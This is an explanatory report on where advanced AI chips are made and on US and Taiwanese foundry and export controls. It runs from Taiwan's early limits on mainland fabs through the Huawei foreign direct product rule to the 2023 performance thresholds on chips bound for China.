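# Foundry access restrictions and the location of advanced chip manufacturing for AI

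## How an AI chip is made and who can make one

Foundry access restrictions are government rules on whose chips a foundry may make. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and its factories are called fabs. Governments also use subsidies, tariffs and limits on investment abroad to influence where the most advanced fabs are located. Both kinds of policy affect artificial intelligence because AI systems run on specialised processors (AI chips, or accelerators) that very few companies can manufacture. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly all the world's AI chips pass through one foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its fabs in Taiwan. Whoever can tell TSMC which customers to turn away therefore has a large say in who gets AI chips. The United States has used this power mainly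 against China, while Taiwan has its own rules on what TSMC may build abroad.

### From design to finished accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell, a data-centre accelerator, is a useful example because the work on it spans several countries. Nvidia designs it in California, producing a set of files that describe every layer of the circuit. The foundry turns these files into masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators, but Nvidia's made up about half of the roughly 20 million the five companies had shipped by late 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

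The fab starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a mask's pattern onto the film, etches away or deposits material according to that pattern, and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The result is a wafer covered with identical rectangular circuits, each of which is called a die once it is cut out. TSMC processes the wafers for Blackwell in Taiwan and, since October 2025, also at its fab near Phoenix, Arizona.

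A Blackwell accelerator contains two very large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data close to the processor and feeds it in quickly. The Arizona wafers travel some 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where TSMC dices them and joins the dies to the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. The joining process, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough short connections between them. As of July 2026, all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was in Taiwan.

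The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea and from the American company Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan. The substrate, the board beneath the interposer, comes mostly from Japan and Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM at about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025 for the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon).

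The manufacturer tests dies before packaging, to avoid mounting a dead one beside expensive memory, and tests again once the package is complete. Across the industry, outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) do much of this work. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products, and describes its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 16 weeks to get from processor die to shipped product.

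So a wafer made in the United States does not yet become a finished accelerator there. Amkor, a US packaging company, expects to start production in Arizona in early 2028, SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from the second half of that year, and TSMC has promised CoWoS capacity in Arizona before 2029. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia does not list it as a manufacturing partner. Until some of the planned capacity opens, closing Taiwan's packaging plants would stop Blackwell production even if every wafer came from Phoenix.

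### Why designers depend on foundries

Cost is the obvious reason for a chip designer not to own a fab. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and a fab pays for itself only if it runs nearly full; TSMC's ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter. A foundry can fill its lines with orders from many customers. Epoch AI estimates, working back from chips sold to wafers used, that the four leading US designers' AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. (Logic chips process information, whereas memory chips store it.) Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest. A designer with its own fab would have to cover the fixed costs without those other customers.

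Know-how may matter as much as money. In a newspaper column, *Chip competition is getting fierce*, the Taiwanese economist Liao Ming-hui (2026) argues that a working prototype is only the beginning, and that the hard part is repeating it on every wafer, every day. Liao sees TSMC's real product as certainty that the chips will arrive and work. The column is opinion, and partisan in its way, but it fits the risks Nvidia lists for its own business. These include foundries failing to master a new process, low yields, suppliers putting competitors' orders first, and the cost and delay of qualifying a new foundry if Nvidia loses one. That cost and delay give foundry restrictions their force. A design follows the rules of one foundry's process, so a customer that TSMC turns away has to find another foundry that is both able and allowed to make the chip, then redesign the chip for that foundry's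 process.

### Process nodes and computing per watt

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Foundries name nodes in nanometres. The number once corresponded to a physical dimension of the transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built, but it no longer measures anything on the chip. The labels are loose even within one company. TSMC counts its 4nm variants as part of its 5nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Nvidia's Blackwell belongs to that generation. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use 3nm, as will Nvidia's next platform, Rubin.

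"Advanced" has no single definition. US export rules on logic chips apply it to the 16/14nm generation or newer, and to any process with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, the gate, which switches the current on and off, lies flat on top of the channel that carries the current. In a non-planar one, the channel stands up as a fin with the gate around three sides or, in the newest designs, the gate surrounds the channel completely. TSMC uses "advanced" only for 7nm and newer. Those generations brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with 11% from 7nm, 33% from 5nm, 30% from 3nm and 3% from 2nm (TSMC, 2026).

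A newer node gives more computing per watt because its transistors use less energy each time they switch. Switching a transistor charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. Smaller transistors with shorter wires have less capacitance, and better transistors work at a lower voltage. If a new node cuts capacitance by 20% and voltage by 10%, energy per switch falls to 0.8 × 0.9², or about 65% of what it was, so the same electricity powers about 50% more operations. Wrapping the gate around the channel also helps by reducing the current that leaks through transistors that are switched off.

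Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, which TSMC made at 7nm. Epoch AI credits recent advances in AI chips to better architecture and lower-precision arithmetic as well as denser transistors, so a designer stuck on an old node can still improve its chips. It can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this takes more wafers and electricity.

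### Yield

Wafer output is a poor measure of how many chips a fab can supply, because some of the dies on every wafer do not work. The share that work is called the yield. It depends strongly on die size, as two textbook approximations show.

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is about

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, by dividing the circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can expose in one shot, the terms come to about 88 and 24. That leaves 64 candidates.

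Now let fatal defects fall at random over the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area S then catches D × S defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is

yield ≈ e^(−DS)

An 800 mm² die covers 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is e^(−0.8), or about 45%, which gives 29 good dies per wafer. At 0.5 defects per cm², the yield is e^(−4), or about 2%, which gives one good die per wafer. Each Blackwell accelerator needs two dies of roughly this size, so a wafer provides enough for 14 accelerators at the lower defect density and none at the higher.

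Defects reduce the yield of small dies much less. The same wafer holds 640 candidate dies of 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor. About 580 of them work at the lower defect rate and 390 at the higher. Moving from the lower rate to the higher cuts the output of working phone chips by a third and of working AI chips by about 96%. A foundry that can supply phone makers at a new node may therefore be far from able to supply AI chips in volume.

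In practice, the formula overstates the losses on large dies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer usable, and designers include spare processing blocks so that they can switch off a faulty one and still sell the die. But low yields affect even the best-placed customer. Nvidia reports that write-downs on low-yielding Blackwell material reduced its gross margin in the second quarter of its 2025 fiscal year.

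### Who makes chips at 7nm and below, and where

TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all reached 2nm-class processes. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung brought 2nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, but this has not won them much of the AI market so far. Liao considers yield and customer trust the weak points of both companies, and Tom's Hardware expects Intel's 18A process to reach industry-standard yields only in early 2027. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company, is trying to go straight to 2nm and has no record of large-scale production. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes 7nm chips without EUV machines.

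Figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking range from under half to over 90%, mostly because they count different things. Some count the sales of one company, TSMC, wherever its fabs are. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the market researcher TrendForce's figure for TSMC's share of the revenue of pure-play foundries (those that make only other companies' chips) in the second quarter of 2026. Another market researcher, Counterpoint, put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 75% for the third quarter, as News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026) reports. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% for the year of a wider market that includes companies that make their own non-memory chips.

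The best-known number, "over 90%", has a similar problem. The US Commerce Department said in April 2024 that TSMC made more than 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) uses the figure once for Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips and once for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI, without defining "most advanced" either time. The figure is probably about right for AI chips, but it should not be used as Taiwan's share of all logic chips, or even of all those made at 7nm and newer.

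Figures for where chips are made are older and lower. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) summarises 2023 TrendForce data that gave Taiwan 46% of all foundry capacity, 68% of capacity at 16/14nm and newer, and 80% of capacity on processes that use EUV. A TrendForce analyst told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's share of 7nm, 5nm and 3nm capacity combined was 80% and would fall to 66% in 2026 (Taipei Times, 2023). Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute found that Taiwan made 69% of the logic chips produced below 10nm in 2022 and South Korea made the rest, according to *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* (Tom's Hardware).

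A reasonable guess is that Taiwan has between two-thirds and four-fifths of capacity at 7nm and newer in late 2026. Its share for AI chips should be higher and may be rising as designers move to 3nm. TSMC's one working Arizona fab uses the 4nm-class N4 process, and the second does not start volume production until the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Until then, TSMC makes its 3nm accelerators only in Taiwan.

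### The vocabulary of export control

Most of the restrictions on foundries are US export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. A company may need one to export goods from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them to a new user or use within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer). The controls still apply after goods leave the United States, so a Malaysian company selling a controlled American machine to a Chinese one needs a licence just as an American seller would. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also apply to some goods that have never been in the United States, including chips from Taiwan.

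Whether a transaction needs a licence depends first on the item and its destination. BIS keeps a list of controlled items with the reasons for controlling each, and a chart of which reasons apply to which country. Certain buyers and intended uses can add further requirements. The main list of such buyers is the Entity List, which BIS first published in February 1997. According to BIS's *What is the Entity List?*, it covers businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. A party can be listed if there is a reasonable belief that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

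Each entry states which goods need a licence and how BIS will judge applications, so a listing is not formally a ban, but the terms are often severe. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to Eight More Entities* describes a batch of eight organisations in Russia, China and Burma for which BIS required a licence for every item under its jurisdiction. BIS also set a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

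Country groups sort destinations by how far Washington trusts them. Their main use, as Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains, is to settle whether an exception to a licence requirement may apply, but rule-writers also borrow them as ready-made lists of friends and adversaries. Five of them matter for foundries:

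- A:1 contains most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states to coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.
- A:5 contains close partners of the United States.
- D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns.
- D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology.
- D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo.

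In BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, China is in D:1, D:4 and D:5. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are in both A:1 and A:5. Taiwan is only in A:6, a lesser tier of partners, and D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. A rule that exempts companies from A:1 and A:5 countries would therefore leave out Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, unless its drafters add Taiwan by name.

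## From keeping Chinese fabs behind to cutting off Huawei, up to 2021

Until 2020, Taiwan and the United States mostly tried to limit China's chip factories, and paid less attention to the chips Chinese companies could order from factories elsewhere. Taiwan restricted what its chipmakers could build on the mainland, and the United States licensed exports of chipmaking equipment. Chinese fabs still advanced quickly. Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, did not depend on them for its best chips, which TSMC made in Taiwan.

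### Taiwan's limits on mainland fabs

For decades Taiwan banned its companies from investing in chip plants in China. The government lifted the ban in March 2002, as the Taipei Times reported, and set conditions that August. TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002), a Taiwanese law firm's summary, lists six of them. A mainland fab could use only processes of 250nm or older. Its owner had to be a Taiwanese chipmaker that kept control of the mainland company and already mass-produced chips in Taiwan on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, then the newest format. The owner also had to report regularly on its technology, sales and staff, and could lose its permit, research subsidies and access to state-supported loans if it misled the government.

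TSMC proposed an $898 million fab in Shanghai in late 2002 and received final approval in spring 2004. To get approval, it had to show that its 12-inch fabs in Taiwan had met the minimum output for six months in a row, according to the Taipei Times. In 2003 a US defence official, Richard Lawless, warned TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, and other executives to consider Taiwan's security before exporting to China or building there. Taiwan's Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates the others, recalled the warning in a 2025 report.

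The 250nm limit put TSMC's Shanghai fab two generations behind the best US production, which had reached 130nm. But the limit was a fixed number, and the government loosened it slowly, first to 180nm and then to 130nm in September 2010 (LaPedus 2010, *TSMC gets nod for 130-nm production in China*). By then, American companies had been making 45nm chips for at least two years.

The Chinese foundry SMIC, founded in 2000 with money from several countries and run by Taiwanese managers, had equipment for 180nm while Taiwan still limited TSMC's mainland plans to 250nm. By 2008 China's most advanced chipmaker was producing at 65nm. Taiwan's rule probably protected jobs and investment at home, but it hurt TSMC in the Chinese market more than it held back its Chinese competitors.

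In September 2015 the government switched to a limit that would move with the technology. *Taiwan relaxes law on tech production in China* (2015), a report by the news agency AFP, describes permission for three fabs more advanced than the old rules allowed, on condition that production in Taiwan stayed one generation ahead. The government wanted its companies to be able to compete with Intel and Samsung on the mainland. That December, TSMC (2015) applied to build a fab in Nanjing that would process 20,000 12-inch wafers a month at 16nm, starting in the second half of 2018. (Taiwan also limited its chipmakers' fabs in other countries, where the required lead was two generations.)

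### US licences and the Wassenaar Arrangement

US officials had a similar lead in mind. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that officials used export licensing to try to keep China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the state of the art. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State replied that this was not the goal of US policy. Yet the under secretary responsible for export controls had described the practice to the auditors in 2001 and confirmed it after leaving office, and Commerce's reply mentioned keeping certain equipment exports two generations behind. The regulations did not include the two-generation limit, so American equipment makers could not tell from them how advanced a machine they could sell to China.

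The practice of keeping Chinese fabs behind was failing. China's best process in 1986 was 5,000nm against 1,000nm in the United States, a gap of seven to ten years. By 2001 it was 180nm against 130nm, a gap of two years or less. GAO attributed the narrower gap to Chinese policy and to foreign chipmakers, which owned or part-owned all of China's eight newest major fabs. US officials also approved most applications to export chipmaking equipment to China. They attached conditions to the licences, but Commerce had never checked in China whether buyers kept to them.

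In July 2008, China was still about one generation behind the United States, with a 65nm process against 45nm, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008). That comparison overstates China's progress because it uses only the best process in each country. About 7% of the chips made in China were within one generation of the state of the art, and most were four to seven generations old. China's leading fabs still bought their advanced equipment from the United States, Europe and Japan.

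This dependence might have let the three suppliers control China's progress if they had acted together, but the Wassenaar Arrangement did not require them to. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. In 2002 the United States was the only one of the 33 members concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. The list covered equipment for 500nm and below, yet European, Japanese and American authorities all licensed machines for China that were at least two generations more advanced than that.

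The arrangement also had no rule against undercutting, or selling what another member has just refused to sell. In May 1998 the United States stopped Emcore, an American company, from selling the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute a machine that deposits thin crystal layers for specialised chips, including some for missiles and satellites. Aixtron, a German company, then sold the institute equivalent equipment. Emcore lost a multimillion-dollar sale, and the US government sent the German government a diplomatic complaint.

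### The EUV machine that never shipped

EUV lithography was much better suited to this kind of control because ASML had no competitor. If the Dutch government refused ASML an export licence, the buyer could not get the machines from another supplier.

In 2018 the Dutch government initially licensed ASML to send an EUV machine worth about $150 million to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed officials and others familiar with the talks. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale under US export rules, which can cover a foreign product if American components make up more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and, according to one source, found that the American share was below that threshold.

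The United States was left with persuasion. American and Dutch defence officials met several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. On 18 July, during Rutte's visit to the White House, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it in the following weeks. The Dutch foreign ministry would not discuss the case and said only that licensing was a sovereign decision. American pressure is the most likely explanation, given the timing and the number of sources, but no Dutch official confirms it in the Reuters account.

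The refusal kept EUV out of China but did not stop the rest of ASML's trade there. The company expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020, because it could still ship the older lithography machines that SMIC later used to reach 7nm. As van Gerven noted in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, US law gave Washington no formal power to stop the sale. The same gap in the law limited its power over TSMC.

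### Why the 2019 listing did not stop TSMC

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and 46 more affiliates that August. US prosecutors had charged the company with breaking American laws and deceiving investigators, and BIS judged that the affiliates might act on its behalf. From then on, anyone sending Huawei an item "subject to the EAR", meaning covered by the US Export Administration Regulations, needed a licence that BIS would presumably refuse. A temporary general licence softened the blow by allowing suppliers to maintain existing networks and phones. (Some rural American carriers still ran Huawei equipment.)

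Everything therefore turned on whether a chip made in Taiwan was subject to the regulations. An item made outside the United States could come under them in two ways. One was the de minimis rule, the 25% test that ASML's machine had failed to meet:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished item

A $50 phone chip that contains $2 of controlled American material, for example, has a US share of 4%, far below the threshold. The fab may have bought many of its machines in California, but they do not count toward that share because they do not become part of the chip. So TSMC was able to continue, and did continue, making chips designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

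The other way was the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how an item was made. In 2019 it applied to foreign-made goods that the United States controlled for national security reasons and to certain military and space items, but only if they were going to particular destinations. It did not cover ordinary phone and telecoms chips.

In January 2020 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering a threshold below 25% in some cases. This would have covered more foreign electronics with American parts, but it was poorly suited to restricting foundries. Even at 10%, the $50 chip in the example would have been exempt. BIS chose instead to extend the foreign direct product rule.

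### The foreign direct product rule of 2020

BIS issued the new rule on 15 May 2020 as an amendment published in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). It added a footnote to the Entity List entries of Huawei and its affiliates, and applied the control only to listed companies with that footnote.

The May version covered two kinds of goods. The first was anything Huawei produced or developed with specified American technology or software, such as a HiSilicon chip design made with American design software. The second was anything a factory abroad made to a Huawei design, if the factory used essential equipment that was itself the product of specified American technology or software. In both cases, the rule applied only if the supplier knew the goods were destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. A finished HiSilicon chip from TSMC met these conditions.

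But the rule applied only to chips Huawei had designed. Huawei could instead buy another company's standard chips, made in the same fab with the same American tools. It could also design chips with a partner, which left the foundry to decide whose design it was.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the design condition on 17 August 2020 with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*. ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* that the control now covered a wide range of off-the-shelf products. BIS also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, bringing the total to 153 organisations including Huawei, and ended the temporary general licence, keeping only an exemption for cybersecurity work. Under the August version, a foundry had to check its production line, the product and the customer.

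Production lines almost always met the rule's test. The rule covers an item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a "major component" that is itself such a product. The specified categories span electronics, computing and telecoms, and include fairly ordinary technology as well as the most sensitive. A major component is equipment essential to production. BIS told one company that "essential" covered any equipment in the specified categories involved in any stage of production, from engineering and manufacture through assembly to inspection and testing. One tester in those categories was therefore enough to bring a whole line under the rule. A machine built abroad from the specified American technology also counted.

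The rule applied regardless of computing power or process node, and it covered both finished and unfinished wafers. One trade association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio chips made at 28nm, 65nm or 130nm. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction with Huawei.

Whether a supplier needed a licence usually depended on the customer. It needed one if it knew that Huawei was a buyer, recipient or end user in the transaction. It also needed one if it knew that the item would go into, or help to make or develop, any part or equipment that Huawei produced, bought or ordered. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company could not protect itself by avoiding questions.

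The table shows how the answer changed for chips from a Taiwanese fab that uses covered equipment, assuming each chip has less than 25% US content and no other control applies.

| Chip | Licence needed after May 2019? | After May 2020? | After August 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Huawei and sold to Huawei | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another company's standard chip, sold to Huawei | No | No | Yes |
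| Another company's standard chip, sold to a supplier for a part that Huawei has ordered | No | No | Yes |
| Designed by an unlisted Chinese company, with no Huawei involvement | No | No | No |

If the answer was yes, the supplier could still apply for a licence. BIS would presume denial, except for items that could support only telecoms below the 5G level, such as 4G, which it would consider case by case.

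### After the cut-off

The May rule let a foundry finish chips for Huawei if production had begun before 15 May and the chips shipped by 14 September. A chip took about two months to make in 2008, according to GAO, and takes longer at advanced nodes, so four months was enough to finish most chips already in production but not to fill new orders. One company asked for two more months. BIS said it had set the period after talking to producers, and that nobody else had asked for longer. The same deadline applied to standard chips that only the August rule covered, so their makers had four weeks.

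TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, after the May rule and stopped shipping to it in September. Huawei had stockpiled chips, but these could only delay the shortage. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to owners who could buy chips without the restrictions. Huawei's flagship phones of 2021 had no 5G, which closely matches the licensing policy. SMIC eventually became another source of advanced chips for Huawei, although BIS put SMIC on the Entity List as well in December 2020.

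Huawei's phone business declined partly because it lost TSMC, but also because the 2019 listing had already cut off its new phones from Google's apps, which mattered a great deal to buyers outside China. The effect on chip supply is clearer. Huawei could still have its own designs made at TSMC, the world's leading foundry, for sixteen months after the listing, but it could not openly do so after September 2020.

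### The argument over reach

The United States was now regulating a Taiwanese manufacturer's sales to a Chinese customer, even though the goods might never enter the United States. BIS presented this as a limit on the use of American technology. Companies that wanted to use the technology could not use it to supply Huawei. But foundries had bought many of the machines before this condition existed and had no practical way to return them, and the rule made no exception for equipment already installed.

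Taiwan's government had not itself barred the trade. It follows Wassenaar's lists without being a member, but it added Huawei and SMIC to its own export-control list only in June 2025, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*. An expert consulted by the Control Yuan said Taiwanese companies were in practice subject to American "long-arm jurisdiction". TSMC's compliance in 2020 supports this, since Washington did not need the year of diplomacy or the foreign government's consent that it had needed with Dutch lithography.

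Industry's written objections were mostly practical. BIS received only eleven comments on the May rule, one of them off topic. One company asked how it could be expected to investigate the supply and design chains of all its customers. Another noted that BIS ignores small amounts of American content under the de minimis rule, and wanted similar treatment for designs in which Huawei had played a minor part. BIS dealt with the second complaint by applying the rule regardless of who designed the chip, which was simpler but controlled more chips.

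American chipmakers also had a grievance, because since 2019 they had needed licences to sell to Huawei while foreign competitors could supply comparable chips without them. BIS cited this disparity as a reason for the August changes. One commenter argued that if the aim was to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, the United States should instead let American companies sell it ordinary ones. BIS declined and applied the same presumption of denial to both kinds of chip.

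The larger worry was that foundries would stop using American tools. A fab with only Japanese and European equipment, and none of the specified American technology, could serve Huawei and any other company that feared being listed next. American toolmakers would lose sales, and the US government would lose leverage over the foundries. The worry was reasonable in principle, since Japanese companies were strong competitors in equipment and a rule that makes American goods a liability gives customers a reason to avoid them.

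The leading foundries did not replace their American equipment. TSMC kept its machines, and in January 2025 BIS was still using them as a legal basis for restricting TSMC's customers. Foundries kept the equipment partly because the rule was so broad. Replacing most of the American machines would not have freed a foundry from the rule if one covered inspection tool remained, and each replacement would have meant proving the process again for every customer whose chips went through it. Huawei was a large customer, but not large enough to justify putting all the others at risk.

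China was different because its fabs had to worry about losing access to the tools themselves. GAO had found in 2008 that Chinese companies could already build some types of advanced equipment, though with significant gaps. Later US limits on equipment sales gave Chinese fabs a much stronger reason to buy from these domestic suppliers, and probably did more than the Huawei rule to push American tools out of China.

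## Performance limits on chips made for Chinese customers, 2022 and 2023

The Huawei rule required a foundry to find out whether Huawei or a listed affiliate was involved in an order. A Chinese designer that was not on the Entity List could still have TSMC make the most powerful AI chip it could design. In October 2022 BIS ended this by controlling chips according to their performance, so that any sufficiently powerful chip bound for China needed a licence, whoever the buyer was.

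### From named companies to measured chips

In late August 2022 the US government ordered the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD to stop exporting the A100, the MI250 and faster accelerators to China, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*. The orders applied only to those two companies. The general rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on 7 October, and its limits on chips took effect two weeks later.

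Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, described the new American aim as keeping as large a lead as possible over China in advanced logic and memory chips. Officials had previously aimed to stay a fixed distance ahead. Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS, told companies that the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI, and that the controls also affected some Chinese companies not named on the Entity List.

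The legal basis was again the foreign direct product rule. TSMC's fabs already met the rule's condition on American equipment, so a chip made there now came under US law if it reached the performance thresholds and the supplier knew it was going to China, on its own or inside another product. BIS would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

The rule also covered designs. If a company headquartered in China used covered American software to design such a chip, it needed a US licence to send the production files abroad. A foundry could not lawfully use files sent without that licence.

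Alongside the new thresholds, BIS applied a stricter foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and the chip designers Hygon and Phytium. A foundry using covered equipment needed a licence to supply these organisations with chips, however slow the chips were.

### The 2022 thresholds and the chips designed around them

A chip fell into the new control category, 3A090, if it met two conditions:

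- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, not counting its working memory.
- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The rule included a condition on data transfer because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number a chip processes. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying the operations per second by the bit length puts operations of different lengths on one scale. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

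Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying the two numbers gives 4,992, which is 4% over the threshold for computing power. Its links to other chips carry 600 GB/s, exactly the threshold for links. The control covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by reducing whichever figure mattered less to customers. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's full computing power but links of 400 GB/s. It did the same with the newer H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, had links of 400 GB/s instead of 900.

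Biren, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2019, was in a weaker position because it depended on TSMC for 7nm wafers and CoWoS packaging. It built two products from the same processor die, the BR100 with two dies and the BR104 with one. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* puts the BR100 at 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 16,400 on the US scale, more than three times the threshold. Biren and BIS defined an operation slightly differently, but the margin was too wide for this to matter much. Biren had to reduce the BR100's data transfer rate to keep the chip outside the control.

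The BR100 had eight links of 64 GB/s each and another connection of 128 GB/s:

8 × 64 + 128 = 640 GB/s

Biren removed one link from the published specification:

7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s

On paper, the chip lost a tenth of its transfer rate and none of its computing power. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the US government could not check whether Biren had really disabled the eighth link. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so switching the link off in software would probably not have exempted the chip.

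Each die had an 896 GB/s connection for joining it to a second die in the same package, and BIS had not explained whether such a connection counted toward the limit. If it did, the BR100 was far over the limit. The single-die BR104 might have been over it too, because its die had the same connection, though inactive. SemiAnalysis also argued that a Chinese packaging company could take BR104s apart and rebuild the dies into BR100s.

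Reports of TSMC's response partly contradict each other. eeNews Europe's *Report TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion* describes earlier accounts in which TSMC and Biren agreed that the chips were below the threshold. Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) then cited one unnamed person who said that TSMC had suspended production. The South China Morning Post reported that TSMC would say only that it complied with all relevant rules.

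Bloomberg's source said that TSMC had not yet decided whether the chips met the threshold, but had stopped making them because of public information that they outperformed the A100. Some of that information came from Biren. On 9 September, less than two weeks after the order to Nvidia and AMD, it had announced that even its slower chip, the BR104, beat the A100 on MLPerf, a standard benchmark.

If the account is right, TSMC refused an order that may have been legal because it could not be sure that it was. Refusing would have made commercial sense, since Biren was a small customer and a mistake could have put TSMC in breach of US law. One company had warned BIS that the rule was so complex that firms would "over-comply" by refusing lawful business. BIS ended the uncertainty about Biren in October 2023 by adding it to the Entity List.

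### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the thresholds on 17 October 2023. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) remarked that regulators seldom move so quickly. BIS had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it controlled. Its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, therefore dropped the condition on data transfer, and the A800, the H800 and Biren's reduced BR100 came under control for their computing power alone.

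The revised rule gave the 2022 calculation a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a more exact formula:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and b is their bit length. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what an AI chip does. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result applies. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but those speeds do not count.

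The other measure was new:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old process.

The strictest category, 3A090.a, covered chips with either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

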